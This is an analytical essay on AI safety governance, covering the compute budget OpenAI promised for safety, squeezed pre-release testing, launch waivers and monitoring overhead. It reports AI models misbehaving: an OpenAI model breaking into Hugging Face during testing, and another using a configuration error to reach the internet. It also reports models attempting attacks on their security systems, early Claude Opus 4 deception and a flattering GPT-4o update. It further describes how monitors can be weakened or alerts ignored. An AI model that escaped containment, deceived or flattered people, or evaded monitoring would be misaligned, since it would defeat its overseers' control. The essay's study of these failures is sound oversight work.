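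AI companies face the same choice with far fewer people. It was part of a dispute about OpenAI in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that the research leaders for each risk were "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). If that is how it works in practice, the specialists still have a head of their own, and it then matters whether the head of safety or a product manager sets their pay and can reassign them.

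The May sighting at OpenAI also suggests that a company needs both central and embedded staff. Somebody close to the activity noticed it, but the company lacked a dependable way to get that observation to people with the authority to stop the work and enough of an overview to see why it mattered. A larger central team might not have seen the activity, and more embedded staff might have seen it and told only their own manager.

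The mixed arrangement at NASA and Boeing therefore looks like the best default for a large AI company, though the evidence for it is a handful of cases. Safety staff would work inside the product teams, but the central head of safety would hire them, decide their pay and promotion, and receive their reports directly. The drawback is that people with two bosses spend time working out which one to please. A start-up with 30 employees could do nearly as well with one respected engineer, a page setting out that engineer's powers, and a director who takes the engineer's calls.

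## Protecting the money, computing power and staff

An owner with a clear mandate and access to the board still can't run an evaluation without computing power and people. AI companies may divide these up every quarter, so a team relying on a four-year promise would have to compete with other teams for the same chips sixteen times. A protected budget is meant to help the company keep its promise by setting aside money, computing power or posts that managers may not move to other uses without higher approval. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, but seems never to have turned it into a protected budget.

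### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team, and the company gave itself four years to solve the problem. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

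Ten months later both team leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

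A few days later Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for it. The team of about 25 published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%.

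The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. This would mean the team suffered because its most powerful member fell out of favour. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which would mean the company never budgeted for its promise. The sources thought that only Sutskever had enough standing in the company to win arguments over computing power. The team would not have needed to win those arguments if its budget had been protected.

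### A share of what?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. The wording allows all three readings because "compute" can mean either machines or the work they do. A team given a fifth of the machines has them every year, while a team given a fixed quantity of work can use it up in one year or spread it over four.

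The difference is large when a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise, and its stock then tripled every year. The table shows the share of each year's stock the team would get under three readings of the promise.

| Year | Company's stock | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
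| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Someone who thought OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it owned each year would expect 800 units over the four years, 40 times the 20 units in the first and last readings. Tripling is realistic for at least part of the period. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

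In this illustration, a team that got 1 to 2% in its first year would have fallen short under the first two readings but not the third. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise, but by then 20 units would be less than 1% of its stock.

### OpenAI's reply

In the summer of 2024 five American senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power it was dedicating to safety research. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz published the letter. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team, but did not give a current percentage.

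The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman restated the promise as giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". This version leaves out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so most readers would probably take it to mean 20% of all the company's computing power.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reply, because the company wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", but it meant contributing to the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts too, the promise becomes very easy to keep. Suppose that in the fourth year of the illustration, 5% of the 2,700 units goes on runs that OpenAI monitors, and that monitoring adds 20% to the computing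 power those runs use. Monitoring alone would then take 27 units, more than the 20 units promised for all four years, and OpenAI would have kept its promise without doing any research on superintelligence.

### Five forms of protection

A company can protect a safety programme's resources in several ways, but its managers can get round each one without openly breaking a rule. The figures in this table are invented.

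| Form | Example | How managers can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | At least 5 units of computing power a year | Leave it alone while everything else grows |
| Share of a growing total | 5% of all computing power each quarter | Count product work as safety, or measure against a smaller total |
| Charge on each launch | Safety testing gets 2% of the computing power used to train the model | Call the new model an update, or use it only inside the company |
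| Reserved capacity | A group of chips that only the head of safety can lend out | Reserve the oldest chips, or borrow them and return them late |
| Minimum number of posts | 40 safety researchers | Leave posts vacant, or give product engineers new titles |

A fixed minimum allocation works well for duties that stay about the same size, such as a yearly laboratory study of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It works badly for monitoring, because the amount of activity to monitor grows with the company.

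A fixed share of resources for safety grows with the organisation, but somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell, so a manager could honestly put the cost under either heading. Publishing the list of projects that make up the share would help. Outsiders can do little with a bare claim of "5% on safety", but with the list they could object if half of that went to customer support software.

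A charge on launches makes the people who want the launch pay for the testing. But it brings in nothing between launches, and it misses models used only inside the company, which can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. It would be better to apply the charge the first time someone outside the team that trained a model uses it.

Reserved computing capacity would have helped OpenAI's team most directly. The team had to ask for extra chips, and managers could refuse. If the team had controlled the reserved chips, other teams would have needed its permission to use them. Reserved chips will sometimes stand idle, which is expensive, so the head of safety should be able to lend them out for a few days at a time, with the right to recall them.

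Staff posts and computing power need protecting together. The OpenAI team had 25 people but too few chips, and another company could as easily have enough chips but too few people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that everyone working on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. A minimum staffing level should count only filled posts, averaged over the quarter, because a company can advertise a vacancy for a year without hiring anyone.

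### The cost of monitoring

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 automatically uses more computing power as the amount of work it covers grows. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning in detail. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power required, so a researcher who wants 100 units of monitored work needs 120. If the work can't start without the extra 20, nobody has to argue for them in a separate budget round.

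Managers can still quietly reduce the computing power used for monitoring by narrowing the rule about what must be monitored. The present rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers any work with tools. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest. A company short of chips could return to a similar approach by classing fewer runs as risky.

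Managers could also make the detectors less sensitive, so that fewer cases reached the expensive investigators. This would be hard to notice from the overhead alone. OpenAI warns that the overhead varies a lot between workloads, so a fall from 20% to 12% could come from better software, a different mix of work, or less scrutiny. An organisation could check by planting misbehaviour in some runs and recording how much of it the monitors catch.

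The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its total computing power it monitors. Outsiders can't work out the size of the commitment without that figure. At 20%, monitoring would use another 2% of OpenAI's total computing power if the monitored runs use a tenth of it, and another 10% if they use half.

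An overhead like this covers monitoring models but not research into building safer ones. That research may need several years of steady support before any particular run depends on it, so a share or reserved capacity suits it better.

### What companies spend and what others propose

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed the best-known target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

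Anthropic's published figure is much lower, although it measures computing power rather than money. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they divide their computing power, and gives a snapshot of the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. A single week may not be typical. The total also excludes the computing power that serves customers, so safety research's share of Anthropic's total computing power would be smaller than 6%.

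Press reports also disagree about a second figure, 12%. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research computing power that goes to research carried out by AI. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) describes it as the share of that AI-driven research devoted to safety. Only the second reading concerns safety, and it would mean that Anthropic's automated research leans towards safety.

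According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also pointed out that the share doesn't measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. This is fair, since a team studying how to write a better release policy needs very little computing power. A company should therefore report its safety staff and spending as well.

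*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a short forum post, proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their computing power once a model scores 205 on an index of AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from the share of nuclear plants' construction costs that goes on safety. The comparison is loose, because a reactor's containment building is a different sort of expense from research, but tying the commitment to a future score gives companies time to prepare before the higher share is due.

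Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the computing power used for research that makes models more capable, rather than set a minimum for safety. In their example, a company cuts such research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The main purpose is to slow AI development, but a cap would also protect safety budgets. With only a minimum for safety, capability researchers gain every chip that safety loses. Once they have reached a cap, they can't use those chips, so they have no reason to want them.

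A cap on capability research gives managers a new reason to mislabel it as safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants auditors to check that the company uses its visible computing power as it claims and that it has no other computing power hidden from them. The second check is probably harder, particularly when a company rents chips from several suppliers.

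Any increase in resources for safety also has to be taken from another use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that it is better to take the computing power from customers alone if they would gain a great deal from finishing the work on more capable models, and to take some from capability research as well if they would gain less.

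In the main version of the model, safety research gets more of the customers' computing power early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Because the starting figures are assumptions, these results don't show how large the real risk is. The result about timing is more relevant to OpenAI's promise, because it counts against leaving most of the work until the fourth year.

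### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) traced the accident partly to years of cost cutting by BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco.

After merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries in 1999 to cut their fixed costs by 25%. Over several years, Texas City reduced its central training staff from 28 people to eight. It also removed a second post at the control board, so one operator was running three units on the day of the explosion. BP had considered connecting the vent stack to a flare, which would have burned the escaping fuel more safely, but had not done it.

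From 2002, a series of audits and studies found serious problems with maintenance and training at BP, and executives in London saw the results. They approved some extra spending, but the board found that it did not deal with the main problems. In 2004 the executives challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25% for the following year. One of the refinery's safety plans listed a fatal accident at the site within 12 to 18 months as a risk.

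BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. It found that BP had not always provided the resources needed to control that risk, but it did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs.

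The Baker panel was more cautious than the Chemical Safety Board about the role of cost cutting. But a uniform cut can damage safety without anyone intending it to. When an executive orders every refinery to save 25%, somebody several levels down makes the choice to leave one operator at a control board, perhaps without knowing what the other departments are cutting. An internal BP review, which the Chemical Safety Board cites, found that people at Texas City tended to accept cuts without challenging them. The extra spending after 2002 shows that a larger budget is not enough if it goes to the wrong things.

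### Defending a programme in a budget round

The head of a safety programme should defend its budget by starting with the decisions that depend on the programme rather than its good record, because prevention gets little credit when it works. A finance director who hears only "We test for cyberattack skills" might expect to shrink that activity by a fifth. The head can make clear what the company would lose by explaining that nobody can approve the spring release without the test.

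The next step is to work out what a budget cut would stop. Suppose the finance director asks whether monitoring could run on a 10% overhead instead of 20%, and the company has 80 similar runs planned. The head of monitoring can answer that half the money would cover about 40 of them. If the company's rules forbid unmonitored runs, the cut would delay the other 40, and the researchers who want those experiments will probably oppose it too. This works only if managers can't easily waive the rule. Otherwise, the 40 runs will go ahead unmonitored.

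Fewer immediate decisions depend on long-term research, but its head can still identify a future decision that will need it and work backwards. If the company expects to decide in early 2028 whether AI agents may approve changes to their own safeguards, and the relevant study takes 14 months, cutting the study from the next budget means deciding without its results. The estimated cost of the cut should also include restarting the research, since the researchers may have left by the time the company wants them back.

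An expected-loss calculation usually depends on a number that nobody knows, which is how much the programme lowers the chance of an incident, so a finance director who wants to cut the programme can always argue for a low estimate. Suppose a programme costs $10 million a year and might prevent an incident that would cost $500 million. If it lowers the yearly chance of the incident from 4% to 1%, it saves an average of $15 million a year and is worth the money. If it lowers the chance only to 3%, it saves $5 million a year and looks like a waste.

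Costs a company has already paid are harder to dispute. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes staff time, delayed research and the damage to other companies.

If the company cuts the programme anyway, the person who makes the cut should sign a record accepting the risk. The record should state the size of the cut, which tests or runs will stop, which risk nobody is now checking, and when the cut will be reviewed. The board committee that oversees safety should get a copy. This budget waiver would have been useful in both of this section's main cases. Whoever refused the OpenAI team's requests would have had to write down how much of the 20% the team had received so far. The BP executive who wanted another 25% cut would have had to see what each refinery planned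 to stop and sign to accept it.

Signing can become routine, especially if managers have dozens of signatures to give at the end of a quarter. The head of a programme may also exaggerate the danger to frighten the signer. One remedy is to keep the records and review them each year. A programme head who wrongly predicted disaster after every cut will find it harder to convince people of the next danger, and a manager whose cuts keep leading to emergency spending will have to explain why.

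### Does protection shelter useless work?

A team that can't lose its budget has less reason to spend it well. It may go on running a test that every model passes, or start an expensive experiment because it has computing time to use up before the end of the quarter. A percentage target makes this worse, because it rewards the company for using computing power rather than for learning anything from it. A company that ignores this waste will probably fail to justify protecting the team's resources as soon as money gets tight.

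Safety research deserves the same tolerance for uncertain results that companies give their other research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power for research and experiments rather than for the final training of models. Many such experiments presumably fail, and managers treat this as a normal part of research.

Gan's model also suggests that promising a constant share before anyone knows how well the research will work is nearly as good as waiting to find out. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable, which is another reason to check carefully what a company counts as safety.

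Most of the waste comes from protecting particular projects, and a company can avoid it by protecting only the total allocation for safety. The head of safety should be free to end a project and move its chips to another one. Unused capacity should go to other teams for the week without reducing the next quarter's safety allocation, because otherwise people will run pointless jobs to defend their budget.

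The company can check routine tests by planting a known fault and seeing whether the tests detect it. Every two years, it could review which research results have changed a safeguard, a threshold or a decision about a model. Some good research will have changed nothing yet, so people who understand the field should judge the exceptions. If a line of research has no such results and no prospect of any, the company should close it and give its chips and posts to other safety work.

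## Keeping safety evaluations in the release schedule

Even with enough chips and staff, a safety team needs time to test the finished model, and a bigger budget adds very little time in the last week before a launch. Most of the important tests come last, so if the launch date can't move, every earlier delay shortens the time set aside for testing.

### Fifteen days that become five

Suppose a company plans 15 working days of testing between the arrival of the final model and the launch. Data preparation overruns and a training run crashes, so the model arrives 10 working days late. Customers already know the launch date, so the company keeps it, and the testers have 5 days left even though nobody decided that a third of the planned testing would be enough.

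Ordinary delays can use up all the time set aside for testing. Suppose 15 days of testing are scheduled after four stages of work, and each stage is as likely to finish five days late as on time. Stages rarely finish early, because people use spare days to improve the model. The testers get their full 15 days only if all four stages are on time, a chance of one in 16. If three or four are late, which happens about 31% of the time, they get no days.

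Five days of testing may also achieve less than a third of what fifteen would. Testers might need three days to set up, six to run the tests, three to investigate odd results and three to write up their findings. More machines can shorten the test runs but do little to speed up the investigation. The short schedule also leaves no time for repairs. On the full schedule, a team that finds a fault on day five could spend four days fixing it and three retesting, and still finish by day 12. On the short schedule, a tester who finds the same fault has to ask the company to postpone the launch, which is much harder than asking for a repair.

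The company could instead set the launch date at 15 working days after the model arrives. The same 10-day delay then postpones the launch by 10 days without shortening the testing. The executives who want the launch also see the delay, which gives them a reason to deal with late data and crashed training runs.

Delaying a release for testing makes customers wait and may let a rival launch first. The company can make the delay less embarrassing by announcing a date only once testing has begun.

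Managers can get round this rule too. They might say the model has arrived when they have only a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, and keep training it while the testers work. The rule should therefore count from the day the company stops changing the model. It should also prevent managers from shortening the 15 days, because otherwise they could cut them to eight instead of moving the launch.

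Testing checkpoints is still a worthwhile addition because it finds problems while there is time to fix them. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic wrote that it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of early versions and had largely corrected it before the launch in May. If Apollo had seen the model only in the last week before launch, its advice would have been much harder to follow.

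### Squeezed testing at OpenAI

The best-known case of a release date putting pressure on safety testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team that ran the tests told the newspaper that they were completed in a single week and that the team did not want to work that way again. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

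The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. However, OpenAI's August report rated persuasion "medium", a level at which its framework allowed release. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI released a model it should have held back, but better evidence that it decided to release the model before it had reliable results.

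In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been giving testers less time before releases. One person who had tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said that testers had six months, and that they found some dangerous abilities only after two. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. METR also wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time". Former staff complained that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints rather than the version it released. OpenAI replied that the two were basically identical.

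OpenAI mainly answered that it now worked faster. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That is a fair reply to a comparison of months with days, since a test that took a week by hand in 2023 may take an hour by machine. But it doesn't address the abilities that testers took two months to find because they first had to work out what to look for.

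By 2026 launches were closer together. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September, followed it with two smaller models later that month, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. The cancellation shows that a tight calendar does not always override the testers. But if each model needs 15 working days of testing, a single team on that calendar would barely finish one before starting the next, and would have little time to repair tests that had stopped working well.

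### Reports that arrive after the product

Outsiders usually learn about a model's tests from a report the company publishes, often called a system card or model card. Several of these reports have come out weeks after the product.

| Product | Launch | Full safety report or model card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
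| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The first card was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it left out important results. Google also told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the launch. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul AI summit, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

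Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said after the launch of Grok 4 that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but for six weeks nobody outside the company could examine the results.

A company that finishes its safety tests before launch may reasonably publish the report afterwards, because writing for the public takes time. But readers can't distinguish that company from one that is still testing after the launch, and by the time they see the results, people are already using the model.

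How a company labels its models matters as much as the deadline for its safety reports. If "experimental" models need no report, a company can offer such a model to millions of people before it has to publish anything. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a report on 14 April 2025, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o and deep research. Both of those reports had come out after the products launched. A clearer promise would cover any model that people outside the company can use, and would make the report a condition of launch.

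### What happens if nobody answers

An organisation designing a release gate has to decide, before any particular launch is at stake, what happens if the safety team doesn't reply in time. The model can either launch on schedule unless the team objects, or wait until the team approves it. If an overworked team misses one deadline in ten, one launch in ten will go ahead unchecked under the first rule and be late under the second.

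On paper, OpenAI has the second arrangement for High models. Its advisory group must review a report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. Requiring these reports is useful in itself, because everyone can see when one is missing. But OpenAI's leaders may decide without the group, so a launch can go ahead even if its members don't respond.

A time limit on reviews could prevent endless delay without letting launches go ahead by default. For example, if the reviewer hasn't answered within two days, the request goes to a deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, a senior executive may let the launch go ahead, but only by signing a waiver.

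### Who may sign a waiver, and who sees it

Someone other than the manager whose launch is late should sign the waiver. The waiver should name the condition that the model has not met, the reason for going ahead, and any extra protection in the meantime, such as limiting the model to a few hundred customers. It should also have an expiry date.

Where the company keeps its waivers matters because people can overlook a problem after a series of waivers that they would have noticed after one. After finding serious damage to a booster seal in 1985, NASA's booster managers placed a formal restriction on further shuttle launches. They then waived it for six flights in a row, up to the last flight of *Challenger* in January 1986. The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials who approved that launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

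An AI company could avoid this by keeping a single register of waivers, which goes to the board's safety committee before each launch. A second waiver of the same condition should need approval from someone more senior than the person who approved the first, and a third should need the board's approval. By then the company either doesn't believe in the condition, in which case it should change it openly, or has got into the habit of ignoring a condition it does believe in.

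An escape clause that lets a company relax its safety commitments in response to competitors, such as OpenAI's, works like a waiver written in advance. Each use of it belongs in the same register as other waivers.

### When to test again

Companies change models after launch, often without giving them a new name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI later wrote that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but that it had no specific test for flattery. It had launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

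Repeating every test after every change would make small repairs, including safety repairs, too slow. A company can sort the changes beforehand instead, along these lines:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training, however brief | All the automated tests, and the expert ones if scores move by more than a set amount |
| New tools, such as a browser | Tests of dangerous abilities, with the tools switched on |
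| More computing power for each answer | Tests of dangerous abilities, at the new maximum |
| A new safeguard, or new standing instructions | Attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Permission for customers to train the model further | Tests on a version that the testers have themselves trained to misbehave |

In the flattery case, the first row would have required only the automated tests, which the update had passed. The company would also need a rule that if an expert is uneasy about an update, it is held until somebody has looked into the concern. Some of these concerns would be false alarms, but delaying an update for a day is much less disruptive than withdrawing it from hundreds of millions of users.

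### Testing before internal use

A safety check before public release would not have prevented an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, because the model was still in testing. The company therefore also needs a check before internal use. This is difficult to design because testing a model requires running it, and the test itself may be dangerous.

The practical approach is to test a model and widen access to it in steps. Testers first run the model in a sealed environment without internet access, then add tools one at a time, and only then let other staff use it. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly carried out smaller training runs and evaluations before allowing its largest planned run to start. The conditions for each step should depend on what the model might be able to do. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke out, and companies will underestimate new models again. Until they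 have the evaluation results, it is safer for them to assume that a new model is at least somewhat more capable than the last one.

### What automated tests miss

Automated tests make safety evaluations much cheaper. They can run every known successful attack on each new version of a model overnight. OpenAI did this with Astra and reported that the model refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these tests can't show how a model will handle new attacks, and Astra still complied with some.

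The same split appears in OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking skill. Some of the evidence that it was Critical came from experts rather than benchmarks. The experts had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws and combined them so that just opening a web file let it run commands on the computer.

People often write an automated test only after something has gone wrong. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models a hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted the attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The test would have been most valuable in June, but nobody had it then.

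Automation can also remove the person who might have asked an unexpected question. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks new features pose to privacy and society. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new and complicated ones, but internal documents NPR had seen showed that the company was also considering automation for AI safety. A questionnaire works fairly well for familiar kinds of feature, but the product team's own answers determine whether a feature counts as familiar.

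Automatic protections can also fail without anyone noticing. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* mentions Anthropic's admission that a configuration error had switched off the company's guardrails. A release gate should therefore include a check that the safeguards are running on the version about to launch.

### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI kept to its schedule when it launched GPT-4o and o3, but in August 2026 it slowed down. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier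 research".

The incident clearly helped, because a manager who wants to keep training can dispute a forecast more easily than a break-in at another company. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, 杨 reports that chief executive Sam Altman denied that any single event had been decisive and pointed to a series of research findings, as models improved faster than expected.

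The other cause was the Critical threshold. Fortune notes that OpenAI's framework already committed the company to pause at that level. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, its managers did not have to debate whether hacking skill was a good enough reason to slow down.

The threshold's wording mattered as well as its existence. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing. The framework did not require the company to halt development then, because the rules for High models apply at release. It is unclear whether the threshold or the break-in led the company to act in August 2026, because it discovered the break-in less than three weeks before it raised the alarm about Astra.

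The pause was probably also easier because OpenAI had no public release date to miss. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the timing of Astra's release was unclear.

OpenAI let each paused job resume once it met the new security rules, and moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. This was sensible, because stopping all work would also have stopped the research that might end the pause. On 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra or cyberattacks were still waiting, and executives gave no estimate of the total delay. OpenAI held back some smaller experiments even after the largest run restarted on 28 August, but it launched Astra in September, so the pause delayed the company by weeks rather than months.

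Anthropic saw no need for a similar step at the time. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Thirty minutes, or two and a half hours

Under OpenAI's August rule for its most serious alerts, the model must stop unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert system may take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after it detects something worrying, so a model could act for about an hour even if everyone followed the rule.

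A second incident soon tested the new arrangements. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that the company again paused training of its most capable models. 华尔街见闻, summarising a former employee's essay, describes what seems to be the same event. In that account, the monitoring system raised an alert but did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later, five times as long as the rule allows.

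The rule relied on people to act, and people may be asleep, unsure of their authority or waiting for another team. It would be safer for the software to pause the run after 30 minutes unless an authorised person has dismissed the alert. OpenAI already had something like this for customers, since the monitoring it announced for Astra's release can stop suspicious activity automatically. Automatic stops will interrupt harmless experiments, and researchers will resent them, but those experiments can usually restart the next morning.

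The second pause was still in force in early October. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after barring internet access during their training. OpenAI had now shown twice that it could pause this work, but both times it did so after a model had escaped.

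### Robinson's objection

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, complained of a similar pattern in an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. In his three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its current framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned because he thought a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" can't take enough care.

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening safeguards when they appear. Robinson argues that this method makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. According to 华尔街见闻, he wrote that he had never knowingly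 met a colleague with practical experience of running such systems safely, and that people who were always sprinting rarely had a chance to consider major changes.

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This was true, as the company had paused twice and cancelled a model in less than three months. But it doesn't fully answer Robinson, because both pauses followed failures, as one would expect of a company that learns by trial and error. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, since its own testers found the problem before any customer did.

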